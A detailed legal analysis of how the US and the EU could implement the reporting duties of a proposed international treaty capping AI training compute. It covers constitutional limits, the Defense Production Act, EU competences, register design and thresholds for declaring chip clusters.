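Companies sometimes invoke the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches against demands for information, but a reporting requirement is relatively easy to defend. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court allowed the Federal Trade Commission to demand reports from companies if the inquiry was within its authority, the demand was not too vague and the information was reasonably relevant. A form asking Hall A's owner for the hall's address, chip models and chip quantities should meet that test, but a demand for "all records concerning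 artificial intelligence" might not.

The law treats on-the-spot demands for records differently. A Los Angeles ordinance required hotels to record details about their guests and show the records to any police officer who asked. A hotelier who refused could go to jail for six months. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule by five votes to four because hoteliers had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced punishment. The duty to keep the records was not in dispute. The Court also refused to treat hotels as a "closely regulated" industry, which officials can inspect without a warrant. It had previously placed only four industries in that category: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards.

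The US Supreme Court has identified only four industries as so closely regulated that officials may inspect them without a warrant, and data centers would probably not become the fifth. A compute law could still require a data center's owner to keep an up-to-date inventory and file it every 90 days, since the owner would have time to go to court before the deadline. If an official arrived unannounced and demanded the access logs, the owner should be able to decline until a judge or another neutral official had considered the demand.

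Physical inspections usually require consent or an administrative warrant, the kind the Commerce Department seeks when a chemical company refuses entry. Under *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), a workplace-safety case, officials can get this warrant by showing a judge that they chose the business under a neutral plan, such as visiting every cluster above a certain size once a year. They don't need evidence that the business has broken the law.

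Undeclared sites are a harder problem. When the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention, it required a criminal search warrant for any challenge inspection of an American site whose owner refused consent. A judge issues such a warrant only on probable cause. If the Senate attached the same condition to an AI treaty, inspectors would need evidence about a suspicious warehouse before they could enter it, and much of the best evidence might be inside. A foreign government's classified intelligence might persuade the treaty body but be unusable before an American judge.

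The First Amendment restricts the government's power to make people speak, and a mandatory form is a kind of compelled speech. Courts have generally tolerated the routine factual forms that tax and licensing systems need. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government may require commercial advertisers to make factual and uncontroversial disclosures that are reasonably related to a legitimate interest and not unduly burdensome. It isn't certain that this lenient test applies to a confidential report about hardware, but a count of chips would clearly meet the requirement that the disclosure be factual.

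Questions that call for opinions are riskier. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by requiring social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism and misinformation. A form that asked a cloud provider whether its customers' models were "dangerous to humanity" would invite the same challenge. Confidentiality doesn't always save a reporting requirement. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down California's requirement that charities give the state the names of their major donors, even though the state was supposed to keep them secret. The case concerned freedom of association, which a commercial customer list rarely involves. But a form that collected the names of every cloud customer, including political and religious groups, would be easier to attack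 than one that asked only about hardware.

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use, and trade secrets can count as property. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) concerned health and safety data that a pesticide maker had given to the Environmental Protection Agency. Federal law had for some years guaranteed that the agency would keep such data confidential, and the Supreme Court held that breaking the guarantee could be a taking. The company had no claim for data it submitted when the law gave no such guarantee. An act that specifies from the start which details will go to the treaty body should therefore be safer from takings claims than one that promises complete secrecy and is later amended.

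Access to the building might also raise a takings claim. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Court held that California had taken property by letting union organizers enter farms, but it said that a government can require reasonable safety inspections as a condition of a business permit without taking property. Treaty inspections resemble these safety inspections more than union visits. The government would owe the most compensation for moving privately owned chips into central facilities, which a law limited to reporting would not authorize.

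### The attempt to do it by executive order

The United States has already tried to collect a list of large AI clusters without a treaty or a new statute. On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden issued an executive order on AI that relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president wide powers over industry for national defense. The order directed the Commerce Department to require developers of the most powerful models to report on their training and safety tests. It also covered anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster, who would have to report its existence, location and total computing power. The provisional threshold was roughly equivalent to 100,000 H100s, so Hall A would have been exempt.

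The authority came from section 705 of the act, which appears in the U.S. Code under the heading "Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel." It lets the president require reports and records from "any person" and inspect premises when necessary or appropriate to administer the act. Congress added in 2003 that the power covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. Willful refusal can bring a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The government can also ask a federal court to enforce a subpoena.

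The Commerce Department treated AI reporting as a study of this kind. Its Bureau of Industry and Security ran a pilot survey in early 2024 and published a proposed rule that September. Companies would have had to notify the bureau every quarter if they had a cluster above the threshold or planned to acquire one within six months. The bureau would then have sent them questions to answer within 30 days. It expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies.

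Critics thought this stretched a law meant for mobilizing factories. The argument for the rule was that the military will depend on AI, so the government needs to know how much capacity the country has and how secure it is. The text of section 705 fits that argument fairly well, but a standing duty to report every quarter looks more like regulation than a study. Courts have also become less willing to accept an agency's broad reading of an old statute since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court ended its practice of deferring to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous laws.

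No court ruled on the question. Biden's order had given the department 90 days to start requiring reports, but the department took more than ten months to publish a proposal. The comment period closed in October 2024, and the department had not issued a final rule when Donald Trump returned to office on January 20, 2025. As the Republican platform had promised, Trump revoked the order that day, almost 15 months after Biden issued it.

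### Whether the same power is available now

The power still exists, but it will expire on December 11, 2026, along with most of the Defense Production Act, unless Congress renews the act. Recent renewals have been short. One law moved the expiry from September 30, 2025, to January 30, 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2025), and another moved it to September 30, 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, updated 2026). A stopgap funding law then amended the act's expiry clause to extend it to December 11 (Congressional Record, 2026). The president signed that law on September 2, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

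The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), dated December 8, would move the funding deadline to March 19, 2027. The act has a separate expiry clause, so Congress would also have to change the expiry date to keep the act in force.

Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 reauthorizations of the Defense Production Act since 1950 and two lapses in the past 40 years, one from October 1990 to August 1991 and the other in October and November 2025. Section 705 appears to anticipate lapses, since it gives the president the power to demand information while the act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". However, a note in the U.S. Code makes the section itself subject to the act's expiry clause, and the Congressional Research Service does not list it among the provisions exempt from that clause. After a lapse,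 a company could plausibly argue that its duty to answer had ended. The government could reply that this reading makes the two extra years meaningless. A treaty declaration due every 90 days should not depend on the outcome of this dispute.

The main bill to reform the act, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026, would extend it to September 30, 2031, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The House Committee on Financial Services approved the bill 41 to 0 in April, but by mid-August the Senate had no companion bill. In June, a proposal submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) would have attached the bill to the annual defense authorization. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

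The bill's best-known restriction, which concerns a different part of the act from section 705, would let the president put government orders ahead of a company's other customers only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The bill would also let more officials collect information, including on how federal agencies plan to use the act. None of these changes would require anyone to declare compute clusters, and even with a five-year extension, a treaty's reporting system would still have an expiry date.

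The present administration has no general objection to the Defense Production Act. In October 2026 it announced up to $150 million under the act for oil refineries, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, complains that administrations of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool of economic intervention. The government also still uses industrial surveys. In November the Pentagon and the Bureau of Industry and Security announced a survey of about 500 manufacturing entities to find out what is holding back 3D printing in the defense industry (announcement carried by Newsroom America). A similar survey of data centers would be a sensible first step for a government preparing to join a compute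 treaty, because it could show how many operators a permanent law would cover.

It would be a poor substitute for that law, mainly because it restricts what the government can do with the answers. If a company asks for confidential treatment, section 705 forbids officials to publish or disclose its information unless the president determines that withholding it would be contrary to the interest of the national defense. Sending Hall A's serial numbers to an international organization is a disclosure. A president could make that determination by arguing that a treaty preventing dangerous AI serves the national defense, but companies might sue. The section also requires the government to confirm, before it asks, that no federal agency already has adequate data. That is reasonable for a one-time study, but companies could raise it as a new objection to every 90-day filing.

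### What the next government can undo

Biden's order was unusually easy to cancel because the department had not finished the rule. A final regulation would have given companies a legal duty independent of the order, and the new administration would normally have had to justify removing it in another rulemaking. This protection is weaker under the Defense Production Act, which exempts its regulations from much of the usual procedural law. A new Congress can also cancel recent regulations by a simple majority under the Congressional Review Act, if the president agrees.

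Statutes last longer than executive orders. The chemical-weapons statute has stayed in force through every change of president since 1998, and American factories still file the forms it requires. State legislatures have also acted since Biden's order was revoked. According to a primer on AI policy from LawAI, a legal research organization, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, require large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. A new president cannot revoke either law by signing an order. But both laws cover developers' conduct and would not produce a list of chips.

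But a president who dislikes a reporting statute can greatly weaken it without Congress changing the law. The Corporate Transparency Act originally covered tens of millions of American companies. In March 2025 the Treasury used its power to grant exemptions to excuse all of them, so only certain foreign companies still had to report.

Canada's chemical-weapons law would be risky to copy too closely, because a minister can make its reporting duty ineffective by no longer prescribing anything under it. An AI statute could leave the technical threshold to regulations but set the duty to file, the filing frequency and the basic contents of declarations in the act itself. It could also cap the size of any cluster that officials may exempt. An administration that wanted to stop collecting declarations would then have to ignore the law openly or ask Congress to repeal it.

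The reporting statute may outlast the treaty. Presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking the Senate, and when members of Congress challenged one such withdrawal in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding whether the president had that power. If a later president left an AI treaty, the reporting law would stay in force unless Congress had made it depend on American membership. Companies would probably ask for that condition, since they would see little reason to keep filing for a treaty the country had left. Without the condition, the government would still have a current register of clusters if it wanted to rejoin.

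## Dividing the work between the European Union and its member states

The 27 members of the European Union have given it part of their power to make laws and treaties, so they cannot determine legal authority from their own constitutions alone. A national drafter has to find out who may sign a compute treaty, who may write the reporting law, and whether companies should file with a national office or with the European Commission, the EU's executive. Signing the treaty, writing the law and collecting the reports can fall to different institutions.

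### How EU legislation limits what member states can sign

In EU law, a competence is a legal power to act. Where the EU has exclusive competence, as in trade with outside countries, member states may legislate or make treaties only with its permission. Where competence is shared, as in the internal market, energy and the environment, member states may act until the EU does. According to the Jacques Delors Institute (2025), the EU and its members usually sign treaties in shared areas together, as mixed agreements.

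Member states can lose the power to make a treaty on a subject once the EU has legislated on it. This rule comes from a dispute over truck drivers' rest periods. In 1970 the six members of the European Economic Community, the EU's predecessor, were negotiating ERTA, an agreement on the subject, with other European countries. The Community had passed its own regulation on drivers' hours the year before, and the Commission argued that the members had therefore lost the power to negotiate for themselves. In 1971 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, accepted the principle but let the members conclude ERTA because most of the negotiating had come before the regulation. The Max Planck Encyclopedia of European Private Law's *External Competence of the EU* traces the EU's implied treaty-making powers to this judgment. Article 3(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU)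 now gives the EU exclusive competence over an international agreement if joining it "may affect common rules or alter their scope". *Recent Case Law on External Competences of the European Union* (Erlbacher, 2017) explains that an effect on EU rules in the wider policy area is enough to meet this test, which the Court does not apply clause by clause.

If the EU adopted a detailed regulation on declaring AI clusters before the treaty opened for signature, member states would probably lose the power to accept the treaty's reporting duties independently. If it adopted nothing, they would keep more freedom, but the EU might still be able to sign without them. Several governments have argued that a treaty in a shared area must be mixed whenever the EU has not yet legislated there. Erlbacher, who favors a broad reading of the EU's powers, answers that "shared does not mean mixed". The Court took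 a similar view in December 2017, when it rejected Germany's challenge to an EU position on an international rail convention. Whether the EU signs alone in such an area is largely a political choice for the Council, where member states' ministers vote.

National security, by contrast, is the sole responsibility of each member state under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union. Article 346 TFEU also lets a member state withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. A government can still promise the treaty body a list of its military clusters, but the EU cannot compel it to provide one.

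The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would involve both EU and member-state powers. Its controls on moving chips across the EU's external border concern trade, an exclusive EU competence. Its ban on training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations would arguably affect the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI. That law lets developers market models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations if they notify the Commission and manage the risks. The draft's register would involve member states' powers because it covers any cluster above the threshold, including military ones.

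A mixed agreement is therefore the most likely outcome, and ratification would be slow because every member state would have to approve the treaty under its own constitution. In October 2016 the parliament of Wallonia, a Belgian region of about 3.6 million people, held up the signing of the EU's trade agreement with Canada. The EU can apply its own part of a mixed agreement provisionally while ratification continues, so under a compute treaty Europe's commercial clusters could appear in the register years before its military ones.

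### Precedents in chemicals, arms, nuclear material and AI

The Chemical Weapons Convention leaves declarations to the member states. The US Department of State and US Department of Commerce's *CWC Treaty Article XVIII* opens the convention to "all States", and the EU is not a state. The EU supports the OPCW, which implements the convention, as its largest voluntary donor and, since February 2024, under a cooperation memorandum, according to the Council of the European Union's *Elimination of chemical weapons*. In Germany the Federal Foreign Office is the national authority, but companies file declarations twice a year with the federal export-control office, BAFA. BAFA checks the declarations and sends the data to the OPCW, according to its *Chemical Weapons Convention*. A manufacturer with plants in Germany, France and Poland therefore deals with three governments.

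If a compute treaty were open only to states, the member states would probably need the EU's permission to join, as they did for the Arms Trade Treaty. Parts of that treaty fell within the EU's exclusive competence, but the EU could not become a party. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 3 March 2014* (2014) therefore authorized the members to ratify it "in the interests of the Union". The authorization came 11 months after the United Nations adopted the treaty in April 2013, and each member then had to complete its own ratification.

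Member states can also vote on the EU's behalf in an organization the EU cannot join. In 2014 the Court of Justice upheld the Council's right to set a common position for member states in the International Organisation of Vine and Wine, whose recommendations influence EU wine law. The Council could probably do the same if a treaty body voted on changes to its list of AI chips and an EU regulation relied on that list.

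Nuclear law gives the European Commission the central role. The European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, has the same members as the EU but its own founding treaty, from 1957. Article 77 of that treaty makes the Commission responsible for ensuring that nobody diverts civil nuclear material from its intended use, according to the European Commission (2025). The Commission's new reporting rules, *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025), took effect on July 6, 2025. Operators must describe a new installation to the Commission at least 200 days before its first nuclear material is due. After that, they must report every change in their stock monthly, within 15 days of the month's end. The Commission has its own inspectors, and it passes accounting reports to the International Atomic Energy Agency under an agreement in force since 1977.

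This timetable would suit AI hardware much better than the annual calendar for chemicals, because Hall A's owner would have to describe the hall more than six months before the first chips arrived. The Euratom rules also require an installation's local management to meet the reporting duties if a company outside the Community controls it.

Two features would be harder to copy. The Euratom regulation lets a national authority file one declaration for many small holders of nuclear material, but only if their combined stock does not exceed the limit for a single small location, equivalent to one kilogram of plutonium. A similar rule would not cover Hall B's 20 tenants, who together have ten times the threshold in the draft AI treaty.

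The defense exemption is the larger problem. The regulation excludes French installations and material assigned to defense, and France and the Commission agree on procedures for sites that might serve both civil and defense purposes. Civil material at a mixed site must still be reported. This arrangement is manageable because France is the only EU member with nuclear weapons. AI chips are useful to every army, so a compute register might need a similar arrangement with each of the 27 member states.

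The EU joined without its member states when it became a party to the AI convention of the Council of Europe, a separate human-rights organization with 46 members. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) sets out the legal reasoning. The convention and the AI Act cover many of the same activities by public bodies and companies, and both exclude national security, military uses and most research. Joining the convention could therefore affect the AI Act, which gave the EU exclusive competence under Article 3(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The Council of the European Union accepted this argument in *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026).

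According to Hoxtell's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2025), Commission officials deliberately slowed negotiations on the Council of Europe's AI convention until the member states gave them a mandate in November 2022, and serious talks began only the following spring. The EU signed the convention on September 5, 2024. The European Parliament consented in March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Parliament, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), and the EU ratified the convention on May 15 (Council of Europe, 2026).

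The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, in the Dutch government's Treaty Database, lists 21 signatories but only one ratification, the EU's, and its latest entry dates from June 2026. The threshold is harder to reach because the EU joined without its member states. All 27 belong to the Council of Europe but cannot ratify separately, so the three ratifications must come from the 19 Council members outside the EU. A compute treaty with a similar rule could face the same delay unless its drafters counted the EU's ratification as 27 ratifications.

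The EU wants 27 votes in the convention's governing conference, one for each member state. If it doesn't get them, the Council of the European Union expects the Commission to propose that the member states join the convention too. The United States and China would probably resist giving the EU 27 votes in a compute treaty body where they had one each.

The legal reasoning for the AI convention would be hard to apply to a compute treaty because it relied on the convention and the AI Act having similar exclusions. The Council of the European Union tells the Commission not to discuss national-security activities in the convention's meetings. Under that instruction, a Commission official could not answer a treaty body's question about a suspected military cluster. The Council also says that any future AI agreement will need its own assessment of who is competent to join.

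### Choosing a legal basis

Every EU law must rest on an article of the EU treaties that authorizes it. The choice of article determines the voting procedure and what the law may contain. The Court normally requires a single article, based on the law's main purpose. It allows several only when the law has inseparable purposes and none is secondary. Four articles of the TFEU could plausibly authorize a compute-reporting regulation.

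| Legal basis | What it could require | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Internal market (Article 114) | A common duty on operators to declare chips, locations and connections | The law must genuinely improve trade or competition between member states |
| Energy (Article 194) | Reports on power use, efficiency and grid demand | Serial numbers and chip-to-chip links have little to do with energy policy |
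| Environment (Article 192) | Reports on emissions, water and electronic waste | The treaty's main concern is not environmental, and members may adopt stricter rules |
| Common commercial policy (Article 207) | Records of chips entering and leaving the EU | It does not cover an inventory of machines that stay put |

Article 114 TFEU is the strongest candidate for the legal basis of an EU reporting law, and the AI Act already relies mainly on it. Suppose Ireland required filings every 90 days from clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, while Germany required annual filings above 1,000. A cloud provider with data centers in both countries would need two compliance systems, and some companies might choose a location for its laxer rules. A common EU regulation would prevent both problems.

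The Court requires evidence that obstacles to trade between member states exist or are likely to appear. In 2000 it annulled a directive banning most tobacco advertising, partly because banning advertisements on posters and ashtrays in hotels did nothing to help that trade. A compute treaty would help the EU meet this requirement, because without an EU law, 27 governments would have to write their own reporting rules at roughly the same time.

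A challenger could also argue that the regulation's real purpose is security. The Court's decisions on this are mixed. In 2006 it annulled the EU's agreement to give American authorities data on airline passengers, holding that the internal market was the wrong basis. Three years later it upheld the same basis for a directive that made telephone and internet companies keep records for criminal investigations, because the directive regulated what companies did and left police access to national law. The Court struck that directive down in 2014, but for violating privacy rights. In 2019 it rejected a Czech challenge to stricter firearms rules that the EU had adopted under Article 114.

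These cases suggest that a duty on Hall A's owner to file a declaration would be fairly safe. Sending the declaration to an international arms-control body is riskier because it resembles the transfer of passenger data, and it may need a separate legal basis. The EU's common foreign and security policy is the obvious place for arms control, but under that policy member states normally decide unanimously and the EU cannot pass legislation.

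The other legal bases could support parts of the system. The EU's data-center energy database is based on its energy powers, but a request for serial numbers would be hard to justify as energy policy. Under environmental legislation, companies report their production and trade in ozone-depleting substances directly to the Commission, which helps the EU meet its duties under the Montreal Protocol. This shows that central reporting can work outside nuclear law, but in that case the treaty and the legal basis had the same purpose. The EU already uses its trade powers to control exports of goods with military uses. A regulation that registered clusters and tracked chips at the border might combine Articles 114 and 207, as the Council's decision on the Arms Trade Treaty did.

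Any member state can ask the Court of Justice to annul an EU law within two months of its publication. Germany brought the tobacco case and Ireland brought the telephone records case, so a government that voted against a compute regulation, or had a large data-center industry to protect, might well sue. Companies can rarely challenge EU legislation directly. A cloud provider would more likely refuse to file, contest the penalty in a national court and ask that court to refer the question of the regulation's validity to the Court of Justice. That could leave the question unsettled for years after companies had started filing.

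It would be safer to ask the Court of Justice whether the AI treaty is compatible with the EU treaties before the EU concludes it. Under Article 218(11) TFEU, a member state, the Parliament, the Council or the Commission can request such an opinion. If the Court finds the AI treaty incompatible, it cannot enter into force for the EU unless the negotiators amend it or the member states revise the EU treaties. An opinion can take more than a year, so one of them would need to request it soon after negotiators settled the text.

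### Where to keep the register

With a central EU register, every operator would file with the Commission, as nuclear operators do. A cloud provider with sites in 12 countries would deal with one office and one form. Officials could also spot a cluster that crosses a border, such as a hall in the Netherlands connected by fast fiber to another in Germany. But if only states could join the treaty, each government would have to answer to the treaty body for a declaration the Commission had compiled.

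Military customers could make the central register's chip count too high or too low. Suppose a defense ministry rented 3,000 of the 16,000 chips in Hall A. If the owner declared all 16,000 to the Commission and the ministry reported its 3,000 through a national channel, the treaty body would count 19,000. If the ministry told the owner to leave out its chips and then reported nothing, the treaty body would count 13,000. EU law could probably bind the owner, because the Court held in 2020 that it applies to telecom companies even when a state orders them to keep data for national security. It could not bind an army running its own data center. A workable rule would make the owner of a commercial building declare every chip in it, whoever rents the chips, and leave state-run sites to national law.

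Alternatively, an EU regulation could set one threshold, form and deadline for national registers, and operators would file with the authority of the country where the chips are. Each authority could add military clusters under its own national law before sending a single declaration to the treaty body. A regulation binds companies directly, so the reporting duties would apply without 27 national parliaments having to pass them.

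Under this design, the provider in 12 countries would have to make 12 filings, and the two connected halls might each look like a separate, smaller cluster. Moving chips could also cause errors. If an operator shipped 2,000 chips from Dublin to Frankfurt, Ireland might delete them from its register at once, while Germany might not add them to its own until the next 90-day update. A shared index of serial numbers would solve most of these problems if every authority used it. If both the EU and its members joined the treaty, they would also have to agree on who submits the declaration, or the treaty body could receive two declarations for each cluster.

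A directive would set the result that member states must achieve and leave them to write the laws. Each parliament could then cover commercial and military clusters, inspections and criminal penalties in one statute. But a directive would probably be too slow. Member states had until October 17, 2024, to write the EU's latest general cybersecurity directive into national law, and the following month the Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 for failing to do so fully. A directive cannot by itself impose duties on a private company, so in a country that missed the deadline, Hall A's owner could lawfully file nothing. National laws might also differ on whether two connected halls are one cluster, and an operator could then avoid reporting by choosing a country that counts them separately.

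National registers under a common regulation look like the best compromise, mainly because they would work whether the EU, its members or both joined the treaty. Each member state would still need a short law for military clusters. A government that never passed one would breach the treaty but probably not EU law, so the Commission would have no case to bring against it.

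## Setting the reporting threshold and the contents of a declaration

The law must specify when a company has to file a declaration and what the declaration must contain. The filing rule, or trigger, needs a unit of measurement, a number and a test for which machines belong to the same cluster. If these are poorly chosen, the law can miss a large cluster or cover thousands of small businesses that have little to do with the treaty's purpose.

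### Capacity, power, chips or money

A law could measure a cluster by its cost, since invoices are easy to audit, but the same money buys more computing power as chips improve. If a later chip gives twice the performance for the same price, a limit set at the price of 16 H100s will leave clusters of up to 32 H100-equivalents unreported. Leased and second-hand machines are also hard to price.

Chips differ too much in speed for a chip count to work well as the reporting threshold, although counting is simpler. Nvidia's H20, designed to comply with American export rules, performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, 15 percent of an H100's speed. A chip from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation can perform about 2,500 trillion. A threshold of 100 chips would therefore mean about 15 H100-equivalents in a data center that uses H20s and about 250 in one that uses Blackwell chips.

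A reporting threshold based on electrical power can be checked against the grid operator's own records. But it could also cover facilities with no AI chips, such as a hall of a bank's payment servers. Power use is also useless for identifying the smallest clusters, because 16 H100s in their servers draw only about 20 kilowatts, as much as many small businesses.

Computing capacity is the best of the four because it depends only on the hardware and follows from the manufacturer's specifications. The formula for TPP, which Scher and colleagues borrow from export controls, is:

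TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions, that a chip can perform per second. In each step the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. That counts as two operations, so the TPP formula multiplies MacTOPS by 2, and then by the bit length of the numbers. An H100 performs 494.5 trillion steps per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16, or 15,824. Multiplying by the bit length stops a chip from scoring higher merely because it works on shorter numbers. An H100 is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but each step counts half as much, so its TPP is about the same.

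The formula uses "non-sparse" speeds. Manufacturers often advertise a higher speed that assumes the chip can skip half of the multiplications because they involve zeros. Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the H100, so an operator who declared that figure would report twice the chip's non-sparse speed.

A statute should give its threshold in TPP rather than as a number of H100s, because the TPP assigned to an H100 can vary with rounding. If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book on superintelligence, has another version of the draft treaty that rounds the H100 up to 990 trillion operations per second. Its limit of 16 H100s is therefore 253,440 TPP, compared with 253,184 in the paper. The difference is tiny, but a cluster of 253,300 TPP would have to be declared under the paper's version and not under the website's.

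### Existing thresholds on one scale

Dividing a threshold in TPP by 15,824 converts it to H100-equivalents. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the American export rule of November 2026 applies above 12,000,000 TPP. That is about 758 H100-equivalents. The rule counts only the computing a data center provides to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo, rather than all the computing it has installed.

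EU energy reporting starts at 500 kilowatts of installed IT power, but how much computing capacity that represents depends on the hardware. Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.275 per chip, so 500 kilowatts supports about 392 H100s. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips draws roughly 120 kilowatts and has the capacity of about 180 H100s. With those racks, the same 500-kilowatt threshold corresponds to about 750 H100-equivalents, nearly twice as much computing capacity.

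President Biden's 2023 order (Federal Register, 2023) set a provisional reporting threshold of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, or about 101,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. But the order did not specify the precision. At 8-bit precision, about 50,500 H100s would have reached the threshold, so the owner of 60,000 could have argued, by counting 16-bit operations, that it had nothing to report.

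| Rule | Its own threshold | H100-equivalents | Hall A (16,000) | Hall B (160) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | More than 253,184 TPP | 16 | Above | Above as a hall; each tenant below |
| EU energy reporting | 500 kilowatts of IT power | About 400 | Above, at about 20,400 kilowatts | Below on its own, at about 204 kilowatts |
| US export rule, November 2026 | More than 12,000,000 TPP | 758 | Above in size | Below |
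| US executive order, 2023 (revoked) | 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second | About 101,000 | Below | Below |

Hall A's size alone would not bring it under the export rule. The hall would be well over the threshold if the developer renting 4,000 of its chips had a Chinese parent company, but none of its chips would count if all its customers were Canadian.

The draft treaty's second test covers any cluster whose chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, the amount on 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues included this test to make it harder to train a model across many small, undeclared groups of chips. It matters most for slow chips with large memories. An H20 has 96 gigabytes, so 14 exceed the memory limit, while it would take 107 to exceed the TPP limit. A national law that copied only the TPP limit would miss clusters that the state had promised to declare.

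### Which machines belong together

Hall B is well over the draft treaty's threshold if the law adds up capacity by building, but nobody in the hall has to file if it adds up capacity by owner. The draft counts by building, since it treats chips that are "physically co-located" as one cluster whether or not anyone has connected them. By that standard, Halls A and B together are a single cluster of 16,160. Domestic law would need to define a site more carefully to prevent an operator from putting up a wall, or a second building across the road, and claiming to have two sites.

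Counting chips by building also leaves a gap. A company that keeps one eight-chip server in each of 50 offices owns 400 H100-equivalents, but no office comes near the threshold. Counting by owner would catch this company, but it could easily avoid that test by setting up 50 subsidiaries, so the law would have to count all the chips held under one ultimate parent.

A network test fits the treaty's purpose most closely, because chips that exchange data quickly enough can train one model wherever they are. Biden's order applied such a test only within a single data center, where it counted machines with links of over 100 gigabits per second. Two neighboring data centers with 60,000 H100s each would have escaped reporting, even with a fast cable between them. The export rule goes further and adds up "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities that share resources, balance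 workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Many ordinary cloud services fit that description, and the firm advises companies to comment on how the rule adds sites together.

Scher and colleagues set the draft treaty's network limit at a total of 25 gigabits per second because that is faster than internet connections outside data centers. But the total grows with the number of machines. If 50 offices each had an ordinary one-gigabit line, their total would be 50 gigabits and they might count as a cluster, although one-gigabit lines are very slow for training. A statute could avoid this by applying a minimum speed to each link between two sites instead of to the total.

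The safest rule would probably require a declaration if any site, corporate group or fast network exceeds the threshold. It should also count the highest capacity since the last filing. If it counted only the capacity on the filing date, and declarations were due every 90 days, an operator could truck its servers to a warehouse on day 89 and bring them back on day 91.

### How low the line should be

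The reporting threshold should follow from what the treaty prohibits. In the draft that is a training run of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 running at 8-bit precision achieves half its theoretical speed, or about 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations per second. Two years contain about 63 million seconds. To make a prohibited run take at least two years, the largest undeclared cluster can have:

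10<sup>24</sup> ÷ (10<sup>15</sup> × 63,000,000) ≈ 16 chips

The reporting threshold rises in proportion to the training limit. If a treaty allowed runs of up to 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the same two-year margin would give a threshold of about 160 chips, almost exactly the size of Hall B. At 10<sup>26</sup>, the threshold would be about 1,600 chips, and only the operator of Hall A would have to declare anything. Governments that find a threshold of 16 chips too low would therefore do better to argue for a higher training limit than to argue about the threshold itself.

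A higher threshold also makes it easier to spread a training run over several undeclared sites, which is why Scher and Thiergart think governments may have to monitor even fairly small data centers. With a threshold of 1,600 chips, an operator could keep three undeclared sites of 1,500 chips each. If the links between them were fast enough, the two-year run would take less than nine months.

A threshold of 16 is a burden. One rack of Blackwell chips exceeds it many times over, and three ordinary servers in a hospital that uses AI to read scans also exceed it. Under the draft, the hospital would have to report its chips to the register every 90 days. If one server broke, the hospital might have to give 14 days' notice before sending it away for repair, because the draft counts broken chips as working ones. Officials in a country with 5,000 such sites would receive 20,000 filings a year, and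 at an hour each, processing them would take about 12 full-time employees.

A short form for small clusters would help, perhaps with the serial numbers filled in from the previous filing. A state could not reduce the burden much further by itself. If the treaty requires an update every 90 days for every cluster above a threshold of 16, a national law requiring only one a year from small operators puts the state in breach.

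### Boxes in a warehouse and chips on order

Counting only installed capacity would leave out machines that someone could install within days. The draft applies to "any set of AI chips" in one place, so 24 H100s in sealed boxes at a distributor's warehouse would count. If the law covered only machines with the power on, operators could easily hide chips by leaving them off. Counting boxed chips is inconvenient for distributors, whose stock changes daily, so a drafter could let them file daily stock records in place of the full declaration.

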